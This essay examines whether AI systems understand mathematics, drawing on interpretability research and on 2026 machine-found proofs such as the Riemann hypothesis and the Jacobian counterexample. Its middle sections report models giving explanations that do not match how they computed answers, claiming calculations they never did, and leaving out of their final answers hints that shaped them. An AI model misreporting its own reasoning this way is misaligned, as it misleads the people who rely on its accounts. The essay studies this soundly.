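A machine can teach people its insight into a theorem only if it has an insight and can state it. A correct proof does not show that either condition holds. The machine may have pieced the proof together from familiar patterns and have no insight to share, or it may have used a good idea and left it out of its explanation.

### Ability or imitation?

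On the abilities account, whether a language model understands some mathematics depends on what it can do with that mathematics, not on how it works inside. Others think that models only imitate understanding, choosing each word from statistics about which words tend to follow which, without grasping what they mean. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes this view and argues against it. The extreme case of such imitation is a machine the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981, which gives intelligent answers by looking them up in an enormous table.

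Such a machine would pass any test whose questions were in its table, so only new questions can expose it. The strongest models of 2026 have proved theorems that nobody had proved before. They can't have looked those proofs up, so it is hard to argue that they only copy. But a model that can prove a theorem may still be unable to explain what a step is for or where the proof would fail.

### Defining a concept and using it

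Somebody who can define a haiku can usually recognise one too. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) point out that exams depend on this kind of regularity. People misunderstand concepts in only a few ways, so a few well-chosen questions can rule all of them out. For example, a student who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get the definition wrong and repeat the mistake in every haiku they write. A model might misunderstand the concept in a way that no person would, and still pass the exam. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that Potemkin supposedly built.

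They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. They then gave each model three kinds of task on the concepts it had defined correctly:

- When the models had to decide whether something was an example of the concept, they were wrong just over a quarter of the time. Guessing would have been wrong half the time.
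- When they had to produce an example that met certain conditions, they failed 40% of the time.
- When they had to edit an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept, they also failed 40% of the time.

GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't.

The models also gave inconsistent answers. Mancoridis and colleagues had them produce an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate query, classify it. The two answers conflicted about 11% of the time overall, ranging from under 2% for o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o. In a related test, Claude 3.5 correctly concluded that two people are third cousins if the grandfather of one's father and the grandfather of the other's mother were brothers, but then marked this answer wrong.

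These results count against judging a model by the few questions that would be enough for a person, but not against the abilities account, under which a correct definition was never enough. The study is limited because it doesn't compare the models' scores with people's. Mancoridis and colleagues instead argue from examples that people who know the concepts wouldn't make these mistakes. The study also covers only models from 2024 and early 2025.

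Results from 2026 are mixed. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares how well models recognise what a character in a story knows with how well they use this to predict or judge what the character does. On one set of stories, Llama got 99.4% of the recognition questions right but only 27.5% of the application questions. On another set, the gap never exceeded 8.5 percentage points, and on a third, Qwen did better at applying than at recognising. *How Far Are We?* (2026) finds that models in a mathematical modelling contest understood the problems well but struggled to solve the mathematical models they built and check the results. Neither result shows that the gap remains in the models that produced this autumn's proofs.

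*TempoBench* (2025) tests skills closer to what a mathematics teacher needs. Models must follow a process step by step and, separately, identify the conditions that caused a result. Leading models got 75–96% of the steps right. In identifying causes, over 94% of the errors by models without extended reasoning, and 75–84% by models with it, involved including conditions that weren't needed. A student makes the same kind of mistake by answering "all of them" when asked which assumption a step depends on.

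### Looking inside

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability also look inside a model to try to work out what calculations it performs. One of Beckmann and Queloz's examples is Othello-GPT, a small model trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. It was never given a board or the rules, but it reliably proposes legal moves, even after an opening that researchers had kept out of its training games. Researchers could read the state of all 64 squares from the numbers inside the model. When they changed those numbers to flip a disc, the model proposed moves that were legal only on the altered board. It was therefore using a record of the board, not just statistics about which moves tend to follow others.

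However, tracking a position, or each step in a proof, doesn't amount to understanding the position or the proof. *Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2026) illustrates this with Don Zagier's one-sentence proof that any prime p that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 is a sum of two squares. Zagier considers all triples of positive whole numbers (x, y, z) with x² + 4yz = p. His rule pairs up all but one of them, so the number of triples is odd. Swapping y and z also pairs up triples, and because their number is odd, at least one must be left unpaired. That triple has y = z, which gives p = x² + (2y)².

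For p = 13 the triples are (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1). The swap exchanges the first two triples and leaves the third unchanged, so 13 = 3² + 2². Many mathematicians can easily check Zagier's proof but struggle to understand it. A system that tracks the proof's steps is only checking it. Gupta and Pruthi don't deny that an AI system could understand the proof in some other way.

Beckmann and Queloz conclude that models understand some things, but through a "motley mix" of mechanisms that work in parallel. Some of these apply a general principle, while others are shortcuts or memorised text, and the shortcuts sometimes determine the answer. For example, researchers found a part of a model that handles the logic of syllogisms correctly, but the model was still less likely to accept a valid syllogism if it began with "All apples are vegetations".

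A mix like this could explain the potemkins, because a model may use one part to produce a definition and another to judge an example. It may likewise use one part to find an answer and another to explain it.

### Adding on a clock

The best-understood case is a small network that did addition and had no way to explain its answers. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it to add modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

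The network soon got all the training sums right but did badly on the others, much like Block's machine with a table that was too small. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100% because it had learned a general method.

The method is easier to follow on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. Each hour is 30°, measured from 12 o'clock.

1. Turn the numbers into angles. The angle for 9 is 270°, with cosine 0 and sine −1. The angle for 5 is 150°, with cosine −0.87 and sine 0.5.
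2. Add the angles, using only multiplication, addition and subtraction:

   cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

   sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

These are the cosine and sine of 60°, which is 2 o'clock. The angles add up to 420°, but the extra full turn doesn't change either value. Every possible answer c then gets the score cos(a + b − c). The right answer, 2, scores 1. Its neighbours, 1 and 3, score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

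On a clock with 113 hours, the neighbours would score 0.998, which is too close to 1 to distinguish them reliably from the right answer. The network therefore uses several clocks that run at different speeds and adds up their scores. Suppose a second 12-hour clock turns 150° per hour. On this clock the right answer, 2, again scores 1, but its neighbours, 1 and 3, score −0.87. Over both clocks, the right answer totals 2, its neighbours total 0, and no wrong answer totals more than 1. The actual network used five clocks. On one of them, each step of 1 turned the hand 14/113 of a full circle.

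The network's only possible outputs were the numbers from 0 to 112, so nobody could ask it for its method. Nanda and colleagues recovered it from the inside:

- They saw that numbers throughout the network rose and fell in regular waves as the inputs increased. A Fourier transform, which separates a pattern into waves of different frequencies, showed that the network relied on only five frequencies.
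- They checked that the clock formula predicted the network's scores. It accounted for 95% of the variation in them.
- They looked at individual units and found that most of them combined sines and cosines of a single frequency.
- They removed frequencies from the network. Without the five, it did no better than guessing. Without the other 95% of frequencies, it did slightly better than before.

The last test is especially convincing, because it shows that the network depended on these waves to get its answers.

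*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a later explanation of why the network switched methods. Training penalised large weights, and the general method needed smaller weights than memorising did. Experiments then confirmed other behaviour that this explanation predicted, such as a network going back to memorising if its training data shrinks too much.

In *Automation Without Understanding*, Park (2026) points out that the researchers could decode the network only because they knew enough to recognise its Fourier structure. Networks that multiply instead of add support this point. Earlier researchers had reported that these networks used "all frequencies" with no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) uses waves suited to multiplication to analyse one such network. Multiplying numbers can be treated as adding exponents, and exponents wrap around like hours on a clock.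 Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5.

Networks that give the same answers may use different methods. *The Discrete-Log Clock* cites other researchers who found a second way that networks add, which they called "Pizza" to distinguish it from the "Clock". Someone who saw only the answers could not tell which method a network used.

Beckmann and Queloz count the clock network as a case of understanding a principle. That seems generous under the abilities account, since the network can't explain a step or adapt the method to another problem. People still learned the network's method without an explanation from it, as they have learned concepts from chess programs.

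### Adding 36 and 59

A language model can give an explanation of how it added two numbers, but the explanation may be wrong. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced the calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) summarises what they found when the model added 36 and 59 without writing out any steps.

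The model worked along parallel paths. One estimated the sum, at about 92 according to Beckmann and Queloz. Another worked out the last digit exactly, adding 6 and 9 to get a number ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

When asked how it had added 36 and 59 to get 95, the model described the method taught in schools: 6 plus 9 is 15, so write 5 and carry the 1. This method is correct, but the tracing showed that the model had used a different one. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from explanations that people wrote, but had to develop its own internal method for doing it.

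An explanation is faithful if it describes the process that produced the answer. Anthropic found that the model's explanations could be faithful on other problems. When asked for the square root of 0.64, it wrote that it was using the square root of 64, and the researchers confirmed this by tracing its computation. But when asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers found no trace of. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to that answer.

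Finding no trace is weaker evidence than finding one, because the method captures only a fraction of what the model computes. People also needed a few hours to interpret the results for a prompt of a few dozen words. At that rate, nobody could check the explanation of a long proof this way.

### How often models mention what influenced them

An easier test doesn't require examining the model's internals. Researchers ask the model a question with and without a hint at a particular answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful explanation should mention the hint.

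Many current models write out their reasoning at length before giving an answer with a shorter explanation. *Lie to Me* (2026) measures how often each of these texts acknowledges the hint. In three of the models tested, the difference is enormous:

| Model | Reasoning mentions the hint | Answer mentions the hint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

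Other models differ widely. Work from 2025 had already found that models may leave the hint out of their reasoning as well. Models are also less likely to acknowledge a hint that applies social pressure than one that involves breaking a rule.

A learner who reads only the final answer may therefore miss something the model had already put into words. But mentioning a hint is easier than explaining where a mathematical idea came from, so high scores on this test wouldn't mean that a model can report its own insights.

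### When an unfaithful explanation still teaches

Mathematicians don't usually report how they found a proof either, and even a motivated proof, in Morris's sense, doesn't have to show how it was found. As Avigad notes, they often revise a finished proof heavily, splitting off lemmas and simplifying the argument. Richard Dedekind published four versions of one of his proofs. So a model that adds by one method and teaches another does something good textbooks also do. A child who learns carrying from the model can then add any two whole numbers.

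This defence works if the explanation contains a complete method that the learner can check and then use without the machine. Carrying is such a method, but the cosine calculation isn't, because a student who imitated it would learn only to write down a plausible number. Steps that a model found by working backwards from a hint may all be correct, but they don't show a student how to find them without already knowing the answer.

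In research, it is harder to tell whether an explanation reports how the model reached its result. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) classifies models' mistakes on First Proof, a set of questions posed by research mathematicians. Some of the models' proofs cited lemmas that don't exist. One relied on a "standard" result that, according to the mathematician who posed the question, was never true. Others treated claims that needed proof as common knowledge. A proof assistant's kernel would catch such gaps in a formal proof, but not in an explanation in English.

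The defence also fails if people want to learn the machine's own method. Suppose the clock network could talk and had learned to explain sums from school textbooks. It would probably say that it adds the two numbers and subtracts 113 if the total is too big. People could use that method, but they wouldn't learn from it that a machine can add by using rotations.

Less can go missing when the machine's result is a proof, because the proof has to contain the ideas that make it work. For example, readers can see that AlphaProof's solution uses remainders modulo ab + 1, but not why this was worth trying. If a model gave a reason, readers could test whether it helped them with other problems, but they couldn't tell from the text whether that reason had led the model to the idea.

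## What do people understand of the machine-found proof of the Riemann hypothesis?

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Programs checked the whole proof within about a day, before anyone had read it. Mathematicians have been trying to understand it since.

### What the hypothesis says

The zeros of the zeta function are the complex numbers at which its value is 0. Some are at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and these cause no difficulty. In 1859 Riemann conjectured that all the others have real part ½, so they lie on a single line. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that, if this is true, we have the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

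One way to see the connection is to go through the whole numbers up to x and add ln p for every power of a prime p. For example, 2, 4 and 8 each add ln 2, and 6 adds nothing. The total is always close to x; for x = 100, it is about 94.05. The gap between the total and x consists almost entirely of waves, one for each of the zeros in Riemann's conjecture. The wave from a zero with real part β grows like x^β. If every β is ½, the gap never gets much larger than √x. A single zero with real part 0.6 would eventually cause much larger gaps, since x^0.6 is 100 times √x at x = 10²⁰.

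Alpöge's proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. These functions are similar to the zeta function and describe, for example, how evenly primes are spread among the last digits 1, 3, 7 and 9.

### Release and checking

Alpöge posted a four-page note and 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, but no paper. According to Fukui, he said that he had not yet mastered the large body of mathematics surrounding the argument, and that it would be inappropriate to post an enormous document nobody could read. In the note he gave that document's length as more than 250,000 pages, and news outlets around the world repeated the figure. Three days later he wrote on X that the figure had been a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) quotes his post and gives the real length as 60,000 pages. *« C'était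 une blague »* (Imperatrice, 2026) reports that Alpöge also apologised and admitted that his code was full of rubbish, but stood by the proof.

Untidy code can still be correct. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published on 21 November, the people behind Lean and its main library certified the proof. They applied four tests that Kevin Buzzard had set out on 12 November:

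1. The formal statement has to be the right one. Alpöge proved the version already in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
2. The code has to compile. Dozens of people had compiled it.
3. The code has to prove that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools confirmed that it does.
4. The proof has to be valid. Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers accepted it. Two of these checkers come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof.

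The first test is more than a formality. Fukui recalls that an early version of the statement in Lean depended on the value of the zeta function at 1. The function has no value there, but Lean assigns it one that nobody deliberately chose. If this value had been 0, 1 would have counted as a zero with the wrong real part, and the formal hypothesis would have been false for a trivial reason. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll showed that the value is about −0.98, and the current statement excludes 1.

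Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that Lean's kernel had accepted every file by the evening of the release, and that an independent kernel got through the exported proof in less than 28 minutes. As Fukui reports, Sutherland also connected the theorem to inequalities that don't mention zeros. One of these, which Jeffrey Lagarias discovered, compares the sum of the divisors of n, written σ(n), with Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n:

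σ(n) ≤ Hₙ + exp(Hₙ) ln(Hₙ)

For n = 12, the divisors add up to 28 and the right-hand side is about 28.32. A pupil with a calculator can check a few more cases. We know from the Lean proof that no whole number breaks the inequality, but someone who has only run the checker can't say why.

### What Alpöge and Claude contributed

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of Alpöge's note. Alpöge writes that he was working on combining two ideas from a toy setting, a much simpler problem of the same kind, and found the right place to apply them to the real one. After that, he says, Claude "far outpaced" him. His timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a determinant related to the work of Sergei Stepanov, to 16 November, when it ends with the generalised hypothesis.

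In 1969 Stepanov found a new way to prove cases of an easier relative of the Riemann hypothesis. This relative is about equations such as y² = x³ + 1 in arithmetic modulo a prime p, and it implies that the number of solutions differs from p by at most 2√p. For p = 7 there are 11 solutions, a difference of 4, and 2√7 is about 5.3.

Stepanov's method uses a polynomial that vanishes several times at each solution of an equation. For example, (x − 2)³ vanishes three times at 2, or with multiplicity 3, because it and its first two derivatives are all 0 there. A polynomial of degree 100 can vanish at most 100 times altogether, so if it vanishes ten times at every solution, the equation has at most ten solutions. To count the solutions to within a small multiple of √p, the method needs a multiplicity of around √p.

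Alpöge wanted to carry this over to the primes, but multiplicity depends on derivatives, and whole numbers don't have any. He and Claude instead used theta lifts, which turn an automorphic form with one group of symmetries into an automorphic form with another. Automorphic forms are a broad class of highly symmetric functions that includes the modular forms in Wiles's argument. In a chain of theta lifts, each lift plays the role of multiplicity. Claude proposed a chain of √X lifts for a sum over the primes up to X, which means 1,000 lifts for the primes up to a million.

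Alpöge predicted that the length of this chain of theta lifts would make other mathematicians fall out of their chairs, then asked what else it could be. The surprise is understandable because mathematicians usually apply one theta lift or a few, and this chain gets longer without limit as X grows. But Stepanov's method also needs a square root, so the analogy points to a length of √X.

If this account is accurate, understanding went in both directions. Alpöge gave Claude an analogy and a place to try it. Claude gave him a missing piece whose purpose he could recognise and explain, though he could not yet claim he could rebuild the whole argument.

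We have only Alpöge's word for who contributed what. Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, *Transformation*, also says that, unlike other recent results, this one seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding the model. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) doesn't know how much of Alpöge's success comes from skill with AI and how much from better models and more computing power, but suspects both matter.

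The note itself conveyed very little understanding. An expert told Quanta Magazine that it reads as if an insane person had written it, and that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously. Like Thurston's "helical wobble", the remark about √X may mean almost nothing to readers who lack the background.

### How the argument fits together

The illustrated atlas *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the proof into 14 components and links them to the Lean code. Its summary has three steps:

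1. **An upper bound from arithmetic.** Take smoothed versions of the gap between the prime total and its expected value, and combine several of them with positive weights. For any small number ε, it is possible to choose the combination so that it stays below x^(½ + 9ε) at every point between Y and Y^(3/2), for values of Y as large as we like. This is where the proof needs the theta lifts. It also uses Galois representations, which were central to the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.
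2. **No zeros to the right of the line.** Suppose there were a zero with real part 0.6. Choose ε = 0.01, which makes the upper bound x^0.59. The wave from the zero grows like x^0.6, so for large enough Y it would break the bound.
3. **No zeros to the left of the line.** The zeros are arranged symmetrically around the line. A zero with real part 0.4 would have a partner with real part 0.6, and the second step has ruled that out.

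An upper bound is enough, even though a gap can also be large and negative, roughly because a wave with deep troughs also has high crests. The range from Y to Y^(3/2) is wide enough to contain many crests. The slowest wave comes from the zero at about ½ + 14.13i and repeats whenever x grows by 56%. Between 10,000 and 1,000,000 it repeats about ten times, and waves from higher zeros repeat more often. The positive weights also matter because they stop the wave from cancelling out when the sums are combined.

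Number theorists know arguments like the second and third steps well. The difficulty and the new idea are both in the first step. The atlas reports that the later deductions were checked separately in Lean, with the upper bound as an assumption, so a reader can study them without understanding theta lifts.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a longer guide to the proof for the zeta function alone. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, wrote it with Claude, Codex and Gemini. He aims for the style of classical number theory and works through the simplest case in full. The first version, from 21 November, had 164 pages, and the second, from the next day, had 265.

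Rubinstein's guide shows how far this explanation had got. He deduces the Riemann hypothesis from an upper bound for a weighted sum over prime powers, which he calls the main inequality, and two other estimates. He proves the two estimates from published theorems, but only reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses, none of which he proves outright. In Hamami and Morris's tree of goals, the guide contains the top of the tree and thirteen branches whose lower parts are missing. Within two days, people could thus follow the most familiar part of the proof, but not the part that had made the proof possible.

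### From code to a written proof

Alpöge had expected others to simplify the proof massively, probably at once. On 25 November Luke Sernau posted a shorter Lean proof of the same theorems, which he had produced with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic. The new proof has 112,827 lines, about 76,000 of them code, and is roughly 1/150 the length of the original. It passed Rubinstein's checks the next day.

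This reduction shows how much of the original was unnecessary, but shorter code is not always easier to understand. Sernau also released an edition for readers, which has about 300,000 lines, nearly four times as many as the compact one. Fukui reports that, by the project's own description, no mathematician had read the compact edition through. Bartosz Naskręcki had AI agents go through it piece by piece, but no person had yet refereed their account.

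By the end of the month there was also a written proof that doesn't rely on Lean. *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Liu, 2026) follows Sernau's arrangement but uses only results from the published literature. It runs to more than 550 pages in six parts. Part III leads to an upper bound on the volume of a lattice cell, Part V to a lower bound on a determinant, and Part VI to the conclusion about primes.

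Liu's proof goes further than Rubinstein's guide because it is meant to leave no gaps. Mathematicians can check it as they would any other paper, and they have to, because the Lean certificate covers the Lean proof and not Liu's text. Written and formal proofs of the same theorem can differ. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a study that found such a mismatch in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations. Even if every line of Liu's proof is right, a reader who has checked more than 550 pages may still not know how anyone could have thought of it. Liu helps by outlining all six parts near the beginning, but the outlines total only about four pages.

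People have also begun to explain the proof in person. On 1 December the number theorist Jack Thorne gave a talk about it in Cambridge, and hundreds of mathematicians crowded into the main lecture theatre, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. A week earlier Anurag Sahay, Will Sawin and Lior Silberman had proposed a Polymath project, in which mathematicians work on a problem together online. One of its aims is a proof that people can read. If Thurston was right that people pick up ideas much faster in conversation than on paper, such efforts may help them understand the proof more than another long document would.

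People are still far from fully understanding the proof. Torres reports that Terence Tao ranked it as the least digested of three AI-assisted results announced on the same day, and that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects it to take years to distil the ideas. Both were writing on 20 November, before the shorter versions appeared, and Aaronson's estimate may prove too long. But no one yet seems to have used a long chain of theta lifts to solve a different problem without a machine's help. Doing so would be much stronger evidence of understanding than another summary.

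### Does a theorem count as progress before people understand it?

On the day of the release, the Association for Human Mathematics objected in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that nobody could reasonably claim to understand the proof or to be responsible for it. It added that no mathematician could be fully certain the proof was correct. The checks answered most of the objection about correctness by the next day, but the objection about understanding and responsibility was fair at the time. The association also argued that the hypothesis is valuable because it has guided the development of large areas of mathematics, and that the announcement does not advance understanding in the same way.

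The association wants mathematicians to make their research independent of AI models and the companies that own them, but so far the work of understanding this proof has relied on such models. Rubinstein used models from three companies to write his guide, and Sernau used Claude to shorten the code.

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, make the stronger claim that an argument has to be intelligible and shareable to serve as a proof. They say that a proof gives people a reason to believe a theorem without taking anybody's word for it, because in principle they can check the proof themselves. Nobody can check 17 million lines of Lean without trusting a program.

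One reply is that the program is open to inspection and anyone can run it, as dozens of people did, so nobody has to take Alpöge's word for anything. A second problem with the claim is that intelligibility depends on the reader and changes over time. Suppose experts study Liu's text next year, find it correct and understand its ideas. On De Toffoli and Duede's view, the theorem would then go from unproved to proved, although the argument would be much the same. It seems simpler to say that the theorem had a proof all along and that people have now understood it. They would still be right that a certificate lacks much of what mathematicians have always got from proofs.

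The Lean and Mathlib communities are content with this order of events. They congratulated Alpöge without reservation and look forward to others explaining the new ideas. There is a good argument that a checked theorem is already full progress. Mathematicians have proved many results by assuming the generalised hypothesis, and those that need it only for Dirichlet L-functions now hold without that assumption. For example, in the 1970s Gary Miller devised a test for prime numbers that was guaranteed to be right only if the hypothesis was true. Eric Bach later improved the test, so that about 106,000 trial values are enough to settle whether any 100-digit number is prime. Programmers can rely on this guarantee without understanding the proof of the hypothesis.

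The blogger Persiflage welcomes the proof as a new dawn for mathematics. Persiflage also tells students that understanding is the goal, and expects mathematicians to reach it together.

Fukui agrees that the kernel has settled whether the theorem is true, but thinks people now have an "understanding debt", his term for the gap between knowing that the theorem is true and having a full explanation of why. He thinks mathematicians have to close this gap because "methods only travel through minds". Unless someone understands why a chain of √X theta lifts works, he argues, nobody can apply the idea to the next problem. This claim now looks too strong, since Claude helped to carry ideas from the toy setting to the primes. The gap still matters to anyone who wants people to be able to use the method. Fukui considers it closed only when they can, so an excellent explanation written by an AI system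 would not be enough in itself.

He also sees a practical obstacle, which is that mathematicians now get little credit for this work because a guide to somebody else's proof is not a theorem. Thurston and Bessis had similarly complained that mathematicians reward theorems over concepts.

The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars for a solution since 2000. Its rules require publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians. Fukui considers the rules out of date for problems like this one, because they come from a time when nobody could check correctness directly and acceptance had to build up slowly. The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, calls the announcement a moment of enormous historic significance. But the institute expects that reaching "the required state of rigorous human understanding" will be arduous.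 It acknowledges that the rules predate today's formal verification, but still defends the principles behind them, which concern both correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding.

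## How have people come to understand other proofs found by machines?

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is so long and recent that people understand little of it yet. Machines found several shorter proofs earlier in 2026, and mathematicians already understand some of those well.

Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles, divides the solution of a problem into three stages. Generation means finding a complete proof, and verification means making sure it has no errors. Digestion means working out its main ideas, how they connect to earlier work, how somebody could have come up with them, and what else they can help to answer. Tao explained in *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, a talk at Stanford, that people who spent months finding a proof used to do much of the verifying and digesting along the way. AI has made generation and verification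 much faster but not digestion, and he calls the result "proof indigestion".

His example was a website that collects the problems of Paul Erdős. Its list of AI contributions awaiting assessment had grown from one or two entries to 20, often from people who said they had no time to check or explain what they were posting. One correct machine proof, about ten pages long, included a proof of a key lemma but didn't identify it as Mertens's theorem, a standard result about primes. A human author would have cited the theorem in half a line, and readers would have known to look elsewhere for the new idea.

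Better writing may not solve this. Tao (2026) warns in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that a proof can be too polished. Human authors tend to slow down, apologise or change notation where they found the argument hard, so readers know to slow down too. As a young man, Tao came to understand how Jean Bourgain thought by struggling angrily through his papers.

### The Robbins problem

Mathematicians were digesting machine proofs long before language models. In the 1930s Herbert Robbins asked whether three equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Two of them allow us to reorder and regroup a string of "or"s. The third, with + for "or" and n for "not", is

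n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

This is true in Boolean algebra, because the left-hand side means "(x or y) and (x or not y)", which equals x. The hard question was whether everything that obeys the three equations is a Boolean algebra. Alfred Tarski, one of the century's leading logicians, could not settle it. In October 1996, a program by William McCune proved that the answer is yes, after about eight days of computing.

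People could check the proof by hand, but it was a chain of deeply nested expressions with no visible plan. Bernd Dahn published a revised version for human readers in 1998, and Louis Kauffman later redrew the argument with nested boxes in place of the symbols. Before the program found the proof, Steve Winker had shown that it was enough to find two elements c and d with c + d = c, which left the program with much less to prove.

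### The Jacobian conjecture

On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge posted on X, "hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx", which Monash Lens used as a headline. He had found a counterexample with the model Claude Fable after Akhil Mathew prompted the question.

The conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to turn a list of n numbers, real or complex, into another list of n numbers. The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much it stretches volumes near each point. Where the determinant isn't zero, the map is locally one-to-one, meaning it sends nearby points to different places. A map can be locally one-to-one without being one-to-one overall. For example, squaring sends nearby non-zero numbers to different places, but it sends both 3 and −3 to 9. According to the conjecture, any polynomial map whose determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere is one-to-one overall and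 has an inverse that is also a polynomial map.

With one variable this is easy, because a polynomial with a constant slope is a straight line. With two variables it is still open. With three, this map is a counterexample:

F(x, y, z) = ( (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy),
y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy),
2x − 3x²y − x³z )

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is a polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends three different points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to (−1/4, 0, 0). A patient student can verify this. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) contains a verification in the proof assistant Isabelle, and other people posted versions in Lean, another proof assistant, on the day of the announcement.

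None of this explains where the map comes from. Its determinant could have had 1,329 terms besides the constant, and all of them cancel. Each of the three polynomials has at most 120 coefficients to adjust, so a blind search would have been unlikely to find the map. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, found simple properties that explain which combinations of x, y and z appear in the map, but not their coefficients.

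Tao got further in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), which he published on his blog a day after the announcement. Others had already explained the example in geometric terms, and he looked for a version with as few miracles and as little advanced algebra as possible. It starts from multiplying two polynomials, L = at + b and Q = ct² + dt + e:

LQ = ac·t³ + (ad + bc)t² + (ae + bd)t + be

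1. **Find a map that isn't one-to-one.** The cubic (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) is a linear polynomial times a quadratic in three ways, since any of the three factors can be L. So multiplication sends three different pairs (L, Q) to the same cubic.
2. **Fix the scale.** Doubling L and halving Q also leaves the product unchanged, which gives infinitely many unwanted pairs. To remove them, Tao uses the resultant, a²e − abd + b²c, which is zero exactly when L and Q share a root. Doubling L and halving Q doubles the resultant, so requiring it to be 1 leaves one pair for each of the three ways.
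3. **Check that nearby pairs have different products.** Since the resultant isn't zero, the root of L is separate from the roots of Q. A small change in L and Q moves the roots only a little, so we can still tell which root of the product belongs to L, and recover both polynomials.
4. **Get back to ordinary space.** The conjecture is about maps whose input can be any list of numbers, but a, b, c, d and e now have to satisfy an equation. Tao adds a second one, that the coefficient of t² in the product is 1, or ad + bc = 1. The solutions of the two equations together turn out to be ordinary three-dimensional space in disguise.

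The last step is the surprising one. If a isn't 0, the two equations determine d and e from a, b and c. If a is 0, they reduce to bc = 1 and b²c = 1, so b and c are both 1, while d and e can be anything. Either way, two of the numbers are free once a is fixed. Tao shows that the solutions for different values of a fit together smoothly by writing all five numbers as polynomials in a and two new variables. Substituting those polynomials into the other three coefficients of LQ gives Alpöge's map, apart from relabelling and rescaling.

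The three points that F sends to the same place now make sense. They come from three ways of writing t² − ¼, which counts here as a cubic whose t³ coefficient is 0:

1 · (t² − ¼) = (t − ½)(t + ½) = (−t − ½)(−t + ½)

L is 1 in the first, t − ½ in the second and −t − ½ in the third. The values of a are 0, 1 and −1, the first coordinates of the three points. A reader can find more such collisions by choosing another cubic with three different roots and a t² coefficient of 1.

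This is a good example of a motivated proof in Morris's sense, although one part still lacks a reason. Tao could have added essentially three kinds of extra equation in the fourth step, and only the kind he chose works. He can verify that it works, but writes that he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation of why.

In August Tao published *A partial digestion of the HRT counterexample*. As the title implies, more remains to be explained. The conjecture, named after Heil, Ramanathan and Topiwala, was that if a function fades away at large distances, a few copies of it, shifted sideways or multiplied by a pure wave, never cancel out. Copies of other functions can. For example, shifting sin x by half a period gives −sin x, and the two add up to zero.

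### Points at distance 1

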